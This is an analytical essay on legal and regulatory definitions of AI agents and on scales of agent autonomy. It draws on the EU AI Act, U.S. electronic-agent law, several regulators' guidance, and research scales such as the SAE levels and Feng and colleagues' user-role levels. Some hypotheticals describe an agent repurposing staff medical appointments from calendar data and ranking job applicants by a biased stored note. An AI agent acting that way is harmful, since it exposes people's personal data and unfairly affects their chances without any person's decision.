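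Treating regression as AI would add few legal duties. The European Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will not be subject to any duties under the Act, because most duties depend on what a system is for. A shop that uses regression to forecast sales, for example, would meet the definition but have no duties. A broad reading of the definition would therefore mainly affect high-risk uses such as lending, where lawmakers wanted oversight. A narrow reading would exclude a system from the Act even if it were used for one of those purposes. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle how the definition should be read.

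### Why the Act has no category for agents

The Act does not mention AI agents as a category, although other governments and standards bodies have begun to define them. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* notes that people use the term inconsistently and for different kinds of product. It argues that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model "are sufficient to cover AI agents", so the rules for both apply. For example, an agent that manipulates people in harmful ways can break the Act's prohibitions, and agents that deal with the public have been subject to transparency duties since August 2026.

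The Commission is right that agents fit the definition, and a modern agent is not a borderline case as the scorecard is. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) goes through the definition element by element. Varying autonomy covers both an agent that asks permission before every step and one that never asks. An agent that remembers earlier tasks shows adaptiveness, and one that sends e-mails or makes payments influences its environment.

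Nannini and colleagues call the omission deliberate. In their view, lawmakers regulated AI systems by what the systems do to avoid revising the definition whenever the technology changed. The history of the 2021 annex supports this view, since its list of techniques had already run into problems before the Act passed. Lawmakers wrote most of the text before agents built on language models were in wide use, so the omission doesn't show that they considered agents and rejected the category. But the wording did cover these agents when they arrived, which is good evidence that neutral wording continues to work as a test of what the law covers when the technology changes.

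It is harder to determine what the law then requires. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its "intended purpose", the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This works for a credit scorecard, which has one use. But suppose a company sells an office agent that can read files, search the web and send messages. One customer has it book meeting rooms, and another asks it to fill a vacancy, so it starts ranking applicants. That is a high-risk use, but the provider may never have mentioned recruitment. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, warn that systems with serious effects could escape the Act's main duties in this way.

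The draft guidelines of May 2026 close part of the gap. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as intended. A disclaimer in the terms of service won't help if the advertising suggests otherwise. The Commission also proposes to assess linked agents as one system when they serve a high-risk purpose together, so that a provider can't avoid the rules by splitting the work between them. Gardhouse and her co-authors welcome the clarity. However, the provider of a general office agent must either meet the high-risk duties or clearly rule out high-risk uses in everything it publishes, even if most customers only want to book meeting rooms.

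The duties also fit agents badly. High-risk systems must be accurate, and providers must declare how accurate they are. A lender can check a scorecard against loans that people did or did not repay. But Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where no single answer is correct because efficiency, fairness and local priorities conflict. They also describe how Anthropic had its model Claude run vending machines in 2025. Claude could find suppliers and manage stock, but it sold metal cubes below cost, and at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices it gave away a games console and lost more than $1,000. A buyer could have learned little from an average accuracy figure about where Claude would fail.

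Agents can also change after a provider has assessed them. The Act allows for some adaptation, but a substantial modification can require a new assessment. When an agent's behaviour shifts gradually through memory and feedback, it is hard to tell whether the change counts as substantial. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways its provider can't trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

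These objections concern the Act's duties more than its definition of an AI system. Adding the word "agent" to the Act would change nothing unless lawmakers also wrote different duties for agents, and they would then need to decide which systems count as agents. The European Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary" and has invited bids for technical help in evaluating the safety and security of agents.

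## How governments and standards bodies define an AI agent

The EU chose not to define agents, but American law has defined a software agent since 2000, when Congress passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN). Since 2025, regulators in Britain, Singapore and several other places have written definitions in guidance and discussion papers.

### The electronic agent of 2000

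The U.S. Code defines an electronic agent as "a computer program or an electronic or other automated means" used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records, at least partly "without review or action by an individual at the time".

Congress needed the term "electronic agent" for contracts. Companies' computers could place and accept orders with no employee watching, so a party that regretted a deal might have argued that no contract existed because nobody had agreed to it. Under E-SIGN, a contract does not lose its legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

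Suppose an online bookshop uses a program whose only rule is to accept an order whenever the book is in stock. A customer tells a modern AI agent to find a birthday present for a ten-year-old for under $30. The agent reads reviews, compares several shops, chooses a book from this one and pays. Both programs are electronic agents because no person reviews their actions when they happen. The definition does not require goals, planning, learning or intelligence, so even an automatic out-of-office reply fits the wording. If the customer's agent asks for approval before it pays, it is probably still covered by the words "in whole or in part", since nobody reviewed the search that led to the purchase.

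The broad definition does little harm, because the provision imposes no duty on people who use electronic agents. It only removes one objection to a contract, and most buyers and sellers want their orders to be binding. A law that required a licence for every electronic agent would need a much narrower definition.

Most of the relevant state law comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute. E-SIGN lets a state that enacts UETA replace the federal rules with it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Ohio's version, which the legal database Trellis reproduces, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or read the terms. UETA's drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool, so whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw that programs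 might learn from experience and change their own instructions, and expected courts to adapt the definition if that happened. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* treats UETA as covering today's shopping agents but finds that their mistakes raise the question of who is responsible.

### Definitions now in official use

Regulators are still studying the risks of AI agents and have not agreed on how to define them. An OECD paper published in February 2026 identifies about ten proposed definitions, according to *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an article from the French data-protection authority's research lab.

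The most practical of the official texts is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA acknowledges that there is no consensus on how to define an agent and lists features that agents usually share. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law points out in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

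In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, published a report in January 2026. In March, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which consists of the ICO and the regulators for competition, finance and communications, published *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, described agents in its *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025). Spain's data-protection agency (AEPD) did so in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). An OECD summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, includes the February paper's own distinction between AI agents and agentic AI.

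*Mind the Gap*, a paper by two postgraduate researchers (Osmond and Jego, 2026), collects further examples from New Zealand, New South Wales and the US standards agency NIST. The table gives each body's wording for a single agent where it has one, and the wording for "agentic AI" for the EDPS and New Zealand.

| Body and date | Status | Key words | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2023 | Framework for managing AI risks | No separate definition of an agent | Autonomy, as a property of AI systems in general |
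| New Zealand's business ministry, July 2025 | Guidance for businesses | "designing its workflow and using available tools" | Planning, tools, action on a user's behalf |
| New South Wales government, October 2025 | Guidance on the government's use of agents | "adapts continuously through learning" | Goal, planning, action, learning |
| EDPS, November 2025 | Foresight report | "to fulfil goals rather than isolated tasks" | Goal, planning, tools, memory, limited supervision, several agents |
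| ICO, January 2026 | Early thinking, not guidance | "autonomously pursue goals" | Goal, planning, tools, action, adaptation, limited supervision |
| IMDA, January 2026, revised in May | Voluntary framework | "independent planning, decision-making, and action-taking" | Goal, planning, action over several steps, some independence |
| OECD, February 2026 | Research paper | "perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy" | Goal, tools as needed, action, adaptation, some autonomy |
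| AEPD, February 2026 | Guidance | "uses language models to meet a goal" | Goal, language model |
| DRCF, March 2026 | Discussion paper, not policy | "can directly impact real-world environments" | Action, increasing autonomy |

The AEPD's one-line definition is the broadest of the recent ones because it covers any system that uses a language model to meet a goal, including a chatbot that translates a letter. The agency's fuller description is narrower. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, an agent's defining characteristic is operational autonomy, the ability to plan and adapt its actions independently in pursuit of a goal.

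None of these bodies held a vote or had to defend its wording in court. The EDPS relied on its own staff, with one named author and two rounds of internal review. The DRCF asked the public for views, and the OECD's expert group compared the features that existing definitions mention most often. IMDA revised its framework within four months, after more than 60 companies commented. Because no company's legal duties depend on these definitions, a regulator can correct one this quickly, but companies have little incentive to test its limits.

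### Where the definitions disagree

The next table applies the definitions to four systems to show how much they differ. The first is a script that orders paper when stock runs low. The second is a chatbot that runs one web search before it answers. The third is a single agent that compares products, chooses one and pays for it, and the fourth is a team of agents that plans and books a trip.

| | E-SIGN "electronic agent" | IMDA "AI agent" | ICO "agentic AI" | DRCF "AI agent" | EDPS "agentic AI" |
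|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper-ordering script | Yes | Outside the framework's focus | Outside the report's scope | Unclear | No |
| Chatbot with one search | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No | No |
| Single shopping agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Team of travel agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it keeps a lasting memory |

The single shopping agent is not "agentic AI" under the EDPS's definition, which reserves the term for systems that coordinate several agents. The EDPS calls a single system that uses tools to reach simple goals an "AI agent". The OECD and the DRCF make a similar distinction. However, the DRCF and the EDPS refer readers to the same academic article, by Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had written their definitions independently. In IMDA's framework, by contrast, one agent is enough to make a system agentic.

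In November 2025 the EDPS wrote that most practical applications were individual agents under significant human oversight, and therefore not agentic AI. By May 2026 IMDA was describing teams of agents as common. Few systems may have met the EDPS's definition when it was written, but developers were soon building more that did.

A chatbot that can use a search engine is a borderline case because regulators disagree about whether looking something up is an action. The ICO excludes chatbots that have no external tools, although it has seen sellers call them agents. A search engine is an external tool, so this exclusion doesn't apply, but the chatbot may be too limited to count as pursuing a goal. IMDA gives web searching as an example of an action but expects an agent to act over several steps. The DRCF is the clearest, saying that retrieving information is not enough and that an agent uses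 the information in a loop of planning and acting to complete a task.

The DRCF is less clear than the ICO about which technologies count. The ICO concentrates on language models and similar systems connected to tools, while the DRCF includes "the full range of algorithmic systems" and gives recommender systems as an example. A program that picks the next video on a website takes in data, makes a decision and acts on it, but it is hard to find a plan or a multi-step task in that process. The example therefore fits poorly with the DRCF's own reason for excluding the chatbot. The paper-ordering script raises the same difficulty.

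The ICO belongs to the DRCF, so it put its name to two different descriptions of agents in less than three months. The DRCF's members were not trying to agree on a common definition, according to a footnote in their paper. That is reasonable for a discussion paper, but a company that had to register its agents with both bodies would need to know which description applied.

### Osmond and Jego's survey

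Osmond and Jego argue that the official definitions share deeper faults. They examined eleven texts, chosen because they deal directly with autonomous or agentic AI and are important in their own regulatory traditions. They judged the texts using technical material from the developers Anthropic, Google Cloud, OpenAI, Microsoft, C3.ai and Meta.

The selection is uneven. Four of the eleven, including the EU's AI Act and NIST's framework, have no separate definition of agentic AI. Another is an academic working paper, and one is a Bank of Singapore press release about a tool that drafts reports on customers' wealth. To represent Singapore's government, Osmond and Jego used a 2020 general AI framework, although IMDA had launched its framework for agents two months before they finished. Their results are a useful list of mistakes to avoid, but they cannot show how common those mistakes are among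 regulators.

They find four recurring faults in definitions of an AI agent. Some definitions describe software in terms that belong to human minds. Some confuse an agent with a group of agents. Others treat autonomy as a matter of degree, and others describe agents as learning when they only store text.

Osmond and Jego object convincingly to defining agentic AI by the number of agents. They explain that an agent differs from an ordinary chatbot because a surrounding program runs the model in a loop. The program reads the model's text as an instruction, such as a database query, carries it out, adds the result to the model's input and repeats the process until the task ends. A single model in such a loop can delete a company's records if it has permission to change the database, while ten models that only send one another messages cannot. The EDPS calls the single system an "AI agent", so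 its distinction would cause trouble mainly if a lawmaker imposed duties on "agentic AI" and overlooked "AI agents".

Osmond and Jego's case against degrees of autonomy is weaker. They are right that putting a model in a loop changes how the software works, and that taking a human away from a chatbot does not turn it into an agent. But two agents with identical loops can still differ in how much they do alone; for example, one may need approval for every payment and the other for none. Osmond and Jego's own definition includes "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree, and they even warn that regulators may overlook "Level 3" agents.

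On learning, they point out that developers usually fix a model's weights before release. What looks like memory is stored text that the surrounding program retrieves and adds to the model's input. They conclude that a system which seems to have learned "has not changed at all". This is true of the model but not of the whole system. If an office agent stores the note "the manager prefers local graduates", it may rank job applicants differently the next day, and someone may lose an interview even though the weights stayed the same. The distinction is still useful to inspectors, because they can read and delete a stored note far more easily than anything in the weights.

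Osmond and Jego do not discuss E-SIGN, although its definition is binding and avoids all four faults. It uses no words for thinking, sets no minimum number of agents or scale of autonomy, and does not mention learning. But it does not distinguish a shopping agent from an out-of-office reply. A definition can therefore avoid these faults and still be of little use for deciding which systems need safety rules.

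### Whether "reasons" and "decides" mislead regulators

Osmond and Jego's most serious charge is that describing agents in human terms leads regulators to govern the wrong thing. If an office agent e-mails a customer's file to a stranger, a regulator who thinks the agent decided badly may demand tests of its judgement. Osmond and Jego would have the regulator ask why the developer allowed the program to send files outside the company. They argue that a language model predicts the next piece of text and does not deliberate, whereas an inspector can check permissions and access controls.

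The natural reply is that such words describe what a thing does, and that lawyers routinely use them this way. A court can find that a company decided to dismiss someone without believing that the company has a mind. UETA's drafters chose the word "agent" for a program that, in their view, had no will. Data-protection law has rules on automated decision-making, which would cover nothing if only minds could decide. Osmond and Jego acknowledge that policymakers have no other ready vocabulary, and they use the same kind of language themselves. In their proposed definition, an agent works by "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions".

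This reply shows that the words can be harmless. Whether they have misled regulators depends on what the regulators recommend. The ICO is a good test because Osmond and Jego criticize it at length. They quote a statement that agents "make decisions and take actions independently", which comes from the ICO's *AI'll get that* (2026), the press release for the report. An executive director was describing what agents will be able to do. For much of the rest, Osmond and Jego cite a law firm's summary.

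The ICO's report itself is more careful. It refers to "reasoning-like actions", and its chapter on legal issues, *Data protection and privacy risks*, states that agentic systems "will not be conscious". One of the ICO's main findings is that a system's design and architecture, including which data and tools it can reach, affect how the law applies. Its examples of poor practice include connecting an agent to databases it doesn't need and having no means of monitoring or stopping it. Osmond and Jego want regulators to look at these choices.

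The ICO worries that organisations will set vague, overly broad purposes so that an agent can handle open-ended tasks. Osmond and Jego also misread this warning, answering that software cannot broaden its own purpose.

Singapore's framework also addresses permissions, although IMDA calls the language model the agent's "brain". IMDA tells organisations to limit the agent's tools, restrict its access to sensitive data and require human approval for important steps. It also separates an agent's "action-space", the range of things its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy in choosing among them.

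Restricting an agent's access to data does not always prevent it from finding new uses for the data it can read. The EDPS warns that agentic AI might "autonomously determine new uses for personal data". Osmond and Jego reply that this can happen only if a developer has failed to restrict access. But suppose a company lets an agent read staff calendars because it needs them to reduce wasted travel bookings. The agent could start using medical appointments to predict who will cancel. That use would be within its permissions, and no person would have chosen it. A regulator needs a way to describe how the agent selected that use, and "decided" is a convenient word.

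Osmond and Jego write that an agent's behaviour is "strictly bounded" by its instructions, permissions and surrounding code. This is inconsistent with their arguments elsewhere. They argue that nobody can foresee an agent's intermediate steps, and they criticize a proposal for law-abiding agents because written instructions do not reliably constrain a model. If instructions are unreliable and the steps are unpredictable, a regulator has good reason to test what an agent tends to do as well as what it can do.

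Their charge would be much stronger against a law that excused a company because its agent was supposedly independent. The official texts do not do this. The DRCF, for example, states that a system's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's responsibility for obeying the law. But the idea appears in legal scholarship. Dahiyat (2020) proposed different standards of responsibility for unattended software that acts autonomously and attended software that acts automatically. Under such a rule, loose use of the word "autonomously" could change who has to pay.

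### What would turn on a binding definition

At the end of March 2026, Osmond and Jego found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI in major treaties, statutes or regulations. Existing law still applies to agents in both the UK and the EU. The four regulators in the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum agree that British law covers them, and the AI Act covers them in the EU. A binding definition would matter if lawmakers attached new duties or rights to it.

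Suppose an office manager tells a shopping agent to buy a printer for under $300. The agent orders 30 printers at $290 each, and the manager refuses to pay.

Whether the manager owes the money depends on the agent's authority to make contracts. If the agent is a tool, as UETA's drafters thought, the manager is probably bound, much as if he had typed the wrong number. If a new law treated the agent more like a human representative, a court would also ask whether the order exceeded the authority he had given the agent, or had led the shop to believe he had given it. He might then escape the contract, and the shop would have to check what an agent was allowed to buy before accepting a large order. E-SIGN's definition would be far too broad for such a law, because it would raise questions about the authority of the shop's own order form.

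If the manager does have to pay, he may try to recover the money from someone else. One company may have trained the model, another may have built the shopping agent on it, and his employer may have changed its settings. Osmond and Jego give the example of a business that takes a freely available model, puts it in a loop and lets it write to a customer database. That business has done more than the model's developer to create the risk. The ICO lists the difficulty of assigning responsibility along this chain as a new risk of agentic AI. In its May revision, IMDA distinguished companies that provide a platform for agents from those that build applications on it.

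The definition could also change how companies design their products. If a law imposed stricter liability on "agentic AI" in the EDPS's sense, a developer could avoid it by giving all the tools to one agent instead of dividing them among several. That could make the product more dangerous because, as IMDA notes, a company using several specialised agents can limit each one's permissions separately. Lenders who redraw their scorecards by hand to stay outside the AI Act would be responding to a similar incentive.

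A duty to identify agents would help the shop, which could ask for confirmation when it saw that software had ordered 30 printers. The shop would also want to know whom the software was acting for. IMDA already recommends managing agents' identities so that organisations can trace the agents' actions. A legal duty to identify agents would need a definition that a program's owner could apply before the program contacted anyone. Under E-SIGN's definition, every automatic reply would need a label. The DRCF's definition might extend the duty to recommender systems, whose users gain little from learning that an agent made each suggestion.

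A log of each step could show whether the mistake came from an ambiguous instruction by the manager, the model misreading the quantity box or a fault in the shop's website. According to the DRCF, the ICO's rules already require traceable logs where personal data is involved, and IMDA includes logging among an agent's usual components. A wider duty would cost far more for a recommender system that makes millions of choices a day than for a script that orders paper once a week. The logs would also contain personal data, and the EDPS is already concerned about how much of people's history agentic systems retain.

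The rule that validates contracts works best with a very broad definition, while a duty to identify agents needs a narrower one. Lawmakers could write a separate definition for each purpose or attach some duties directly to what software can do. For example, a law might require human approval and a log whenever a program can spend more than $5,000 without a person checking. IMDA suggests approval for payments above a preset amount, and the DRCF wants clear thresholds for when an agent must ask a person.

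Such a rule would not need the word "agent". It would apply equally to a simple payment script, which can also empty a bank account. It would cover the $8,700 order for 30 printers, but not an agent's 30 separate orders for one printer each, unless the limit applied to the total.

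## Degrees of agency: scales, levels and borderline systems

A regulator can grade how far a system acts on its own and attach heavier duties to the higher grades, instead of deciding whether the system is an agent. The best-known precedent is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, which sorts driving automation into six levels. SAE, an association of engineers and technical experts that writes vehicle standards, first issued J3016 in 2014 and prepared the 2021 edition with the International Organization for Standardization.

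### The six levels of driving automation

| Level | Name | Who drives while the feature is on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The person |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The person, while the system handles either steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial automation | The person, who watches the road while the system handles both |
| 3 | Conditional automation | The system, in certain conditions, but the person must take over when asked |
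| 4 | High automation | The system, in certain conditions, even if nobody responds to a request to take over |
| 5 | Full automation | The system, wherever a human driver could manage |

The most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. In a motorway jam, a Level 2 car and a Level 3 car can both steer, brake and accelerate by themselves, so someone at the roadside could not tell them apart. In the Level 2 car, the driver must keep watching the road for hazards, such as a ladder that has fallen off a lorry. In the Level 3 car, the system monitors the road and the person only has to respond when it asks them to take over, according to an earlier version of the levels in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*. The levels describe the roles that the designers gave the person and the machine, whether or not the person performs theirs. According to SAE International, a driver who ignores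 the road while using Level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver.

A level also applies to a feature, not to a whole car. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that this is because a feature may be switched off or unavailable. The same car can be at Level 3 in a traffic jam and at Level 0 ten minutes later on a country road.

J3016 is voluntary and imposes no requirements, but SAE hoped it would help lawmakers decide what their rules should cover. The US Department of Transportation used the six levels in its policy on automated vehicles, according to Truckinginfo's *SAE International Clarifies Levels of Driving Automation in New Chart*. California wrote them into binding rules that required companies to have a permit to test cars on public roads at Levels 3 to 5, but not at Level 2.

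Manufacturers then had a reason to declare Level 2. The level depends on what the designers intended, so a regulator cannot determine it from a test drive. *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report*, by a car industry research consortium, acknowledges that classifying a feature correctly requires the manufacturer's description of its proper use. In 2020 Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that its feature for driving on city streets was Level 2 because the driver had to supervise it. Critics such as the safety engineer Philip Koopman objected that a company could avoid the rules for automated vehicles simply by declaring Level 2.

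Declaring a driving feature Level 2 has a practical effect, because the company must then tell its customers to watch the road. But people supervise badly when a machine rarely fails, and the feature remains Level 2 whether or not they watch.

### What researchers meant by an agent

Computer scientists defined agents long before anyone built them on language models. In 1995 Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings listed four properties: an agent works without direct human intervention, communicates with people or other agents, responds to changes around it and takes the initiative in pursuing its goals. They also described a stronger notion of agency, common among researchers who designed programs around beliefs, desires and intentions.

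Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published a much broader definition in their textbook the same year. It covers anything that people can regard as sensing its surroundings and acting on them, for instance with a motor or a screen. Russell and Norvig did not mind that a thermostat fits this definition, because they meant the word as a tool for analysing systems, not for dividing the world into agents and non-agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) quote the definition alongside six others in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*.

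Stan Franklin and Art Graesser wanted to separate agents from ordinary programs. Under their 1996 definition, an agent acts over time "in pursuit of its own agenda" and in a way that affects what it senses later. A payroll program doesn't qualify, because the payslips it produces normally have no effect on the data it reads the next month. A thermostat does, since the heating it turns on changes the temperature it measures next.

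These researchers also used "autonomy" in different ways. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes Russell and Norvig's view that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perceptions and learning. An ordinary thermostat has no autonomy by that standard. Most recent scales measure how little people are involved, so a thermostat that runs all winter without anyone touching it would score high on them.

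### Four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four separate scales rather than one, grading autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality each from 0 to 5. They drew these properties from the seven definitions and adapted the autonomy grades from the SAE levels.

| Grade | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | No goal | No task in any domain |
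| 1 | Does one automated task | One goal, pursued directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks while a person stands ready to take over | One goal that takes a complex series of actions | A family of similar tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs a person's input on critical decisions | Several subgoals, pursued fairly directly | Several different domains |
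| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances | Many subgoals that it must balance and put in order | Most domains of human thought |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Can also set its own goals and interpret vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

Efficacy, the power to affect the world, depends on how much a system can change its surroundings and on what those surroundings are. In a "mediated" environment, the system affects the real world only through people who act on its output.

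| Impact | Simulated environment | Mediated environment | Physical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only observes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

These properties are harder to measure than to list. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that researchers have no standard method for measuring autonomy, and an assessor would have to decide which of a system's decisions are "critical".

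For efficacy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring empowerment, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how far a system's actions can influence what it senses afterwards. They put the boundaries between minor, intermediate and comprehensive impact at about 0.33 and 0.67. Empowerment doesn't measure whether the changes matter to anyone, and the grid accounts for that only crudely, through the type of environment. A thermostat has a minor impact on a physical environment, which gives it a 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, gets the same grade when it can use tools such as a web browser. An agent that deletes a company's customer database doesn't fit any column well, because it needs no human intermediary and handles no physical object. They describe the grid as a rough guide that needs refinement, but the lack of a suitable column is a large gap in a scheme for agents that mostly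 act on software.

Goal complexity is easier to test. An assessor can record the longest tasks that a system completes reliably, measuring length by the time or number of steps that people need. Length is only a proxy for complexity, because a person might take two days to rename 10,000 files by hand without making a difficult decision. For generality, an assessor can count the tasks on which a system reaches a set standard, but someone has to choose the tasks and the standard.

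Kasirzadeh and Gabriel then graded four systems, including Waymo's driverless car and AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These profiles show differences that a single score would hide. The car is more autonomous than Claude and can do more physical damage, but it can only drive. A regulator could test it thoroughly on roads, whereas nobody could list every task that people might give Claude. The profiles also depend heavily on interpretation. AlphaGo might have earned a 3 for efficacy because it completely masters its small simulated world, which could count as comprehensive impact. It gets a 1 because it can affect only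 the outcome of a game, not its rules.

### The user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades only autonomy, which it defines as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, so each level describes what the user does. The paper illustrates the levels with one agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents. At each level, the agent gets the same request, to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

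| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request | Everything; the agent acts only when the user asks or approves |
| L2 | Collaborator | They agree on a plan and divide the work; the agent reads reports while the user analyses data | The user can edit the agent's work or take over at any time |
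| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks which topics to explore further | The user can request changes but may be unable to take over |
| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or permission for an important step | The user approves or refuses, and can say in advance what needs approval |
| L5 | Observer | The agent produces the finished report alone | The user can read the logs and switch the agent off |

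The model, tools and computer are the same in every row, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability.

They also distinguish autonomy from "agency", which depends on what the agent's tools let it do. A program that can only use a calculator but runs unattended all day has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

The level numbers and names in Feng and colleagues' scale are easy to confuse with those in other scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes one in which Level 2 is "AI as a consultant" and Level 3 is "AI as a collaborator". Feng and colleagues' names describe the user instead, who is a collaborator at L2 and a consultant at L3. A law that referred to "Level 3 agents" would therefore have to specify which scale it used.

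Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", which rates an agent's autonomy by how much help it needs to pass a set of tasks. The assessor chooses the tasks and a pass mark, such as 80%, and first runs the agent without help. If it passes, it is at L5. If it fails, a user gives the kind of approvals typical of L4, then the advice typical of L3, and so on until the agent passes.

This test makes an agent's level depend partly on its capability. An agent that gives its user no way to intervene and fails half its tasks is at L5 by definition, since its developers designed it to run alone, but it would fail the L5 test. A regulator who relied on the test could treat an unreliable agent as less autonomous and subject it to lighter rules. The result also depends on the tasks, because an agent that needs no help booking a restaurant may need a lot of help with a tax return.

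Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government agency or a non-profit, certify the highest level at which an agent can operate. Companies can also use the levels internally. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts them for agents that organisations build for themselves and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

Even with graded levels of agency, lawmakers must still decide which levels carry which duties. If the strictest duties began at L5, a developer could avoid them by adding an approval button, which users might click without reading what they were approving. Feng and colleagues recognise this danger, concluding that an L5 agent that can earn money by itself poses similar risks to an L4 agent that can do so after one simple approval. Tesla's critics made a similar complaint about drivers who only nominally supervise their cars.

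### What the AI Agent Index lets in

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) declined to define "agent" in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a public database of deployed agents. To decide which products to include, they required each one to pass four tests of agency.

The product had to reach at least grade 3 for autonomy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, a grade that Staufer and colleagues equate with L2 on Feng's scale. Given a general request without step-by-step instructions, it had to be able to make at least three tool calls by itself, such as running a search or changing a file. It also needed permission to change things on a computer, and had to be able to choose its tools, adapt to new tasks and cope with incomplete instructions.

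Under the remaining criteria, the product or its developer had to be prominent, for example through 10,000 online searches or a company valuation of at least $1 billion. The product also had to be publicly available, usable without engineering skills and suitable for general tasks. Searches with AI models produced 95 candidates, of which 30 qualified as of 31 December 2025. Twelve were chat products, five worked mainly through a browser or a device's screen, and 13 were platforms businesses use to build agents.

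The minimum of three tool calls is as arbitrary as any threshold, but it is much easier to check than "long-term planning", the property it stands in for. Staufer and colleagues still relied on public documents and demonstrations rather than testing how the products behaved.

Most of the instructive borderline cases are coding tools. The AI Agent Index excludes GitHub Copilot because it is only for coding. It includes Claude Code, which Anthropic also advertises for coding, because people can use it for general tasks that it carries out through code. Cursor, Devin and Replit Agent were also candidates, but they are not among the 30 products on the index's website. Staufer and colleagues don't explain each omission, but the most likely reason is the rule against specialised products. Feng and colleagues had used Devin as an example of an L4 agent, so a product can be highly autonomous and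 still not qualify.

Staufer and colleagues also distinguish browser agents from the web-search functions of ChatGPT and Claude, which mostly retrieve and summarise information. The index still includes ChatGPT and Claude, as chat applications with more extensive tools.

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had looser criteria than the next edition and listed 67 systems. It excluded any system that was not meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT-4o, which could already search the web. Talkdesk and Vonage's virtual assistant failed that test. A comparison with a familiar product is easy to understand, but the product can change, and a year later the index included ChatGPT.

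### Five systems under three definitions

The next table compares Russell and Norvig's definition, the one in the Singaporean regulator IMDA's framework, and Feng's levels. The five systems are:

- a thermostat that turns on the heating below 19 degrees;
- a chatbot that can only write replies;
- a chatbot that runs one web search before it replies;
- a fixed workflow in which a language model labels each incoming e-mail as a complaint, an invoice or something else, and an ordinary program files it in the matching folder;
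- a coding agent that spends a day rebuilding a shop's payment page, running tests and correcting its own mistakes.

| System | Russell and Norvig | IMDA | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Agent | Outside the framework's focus | Outside the scale |
| Chatbot without tools | Agent | Not an agent | L1 at most |
| Chatbot with one search | Agent | Unclear | L1 |
| Fixed e-mail workflow | Agent | Probably not an agent | L5 by the user's role, although it makes no plans |
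| Coding agent | Agent | Agent | L1 to L5, depending on its permissions |

Russell and Norvig's definition includes all five systems because it requires only perception and action, and even the chatbot without tools receives text and displays an answer. This breadth suits a textbook on designing such systems, but it would not help a regulator single out the coding agent.

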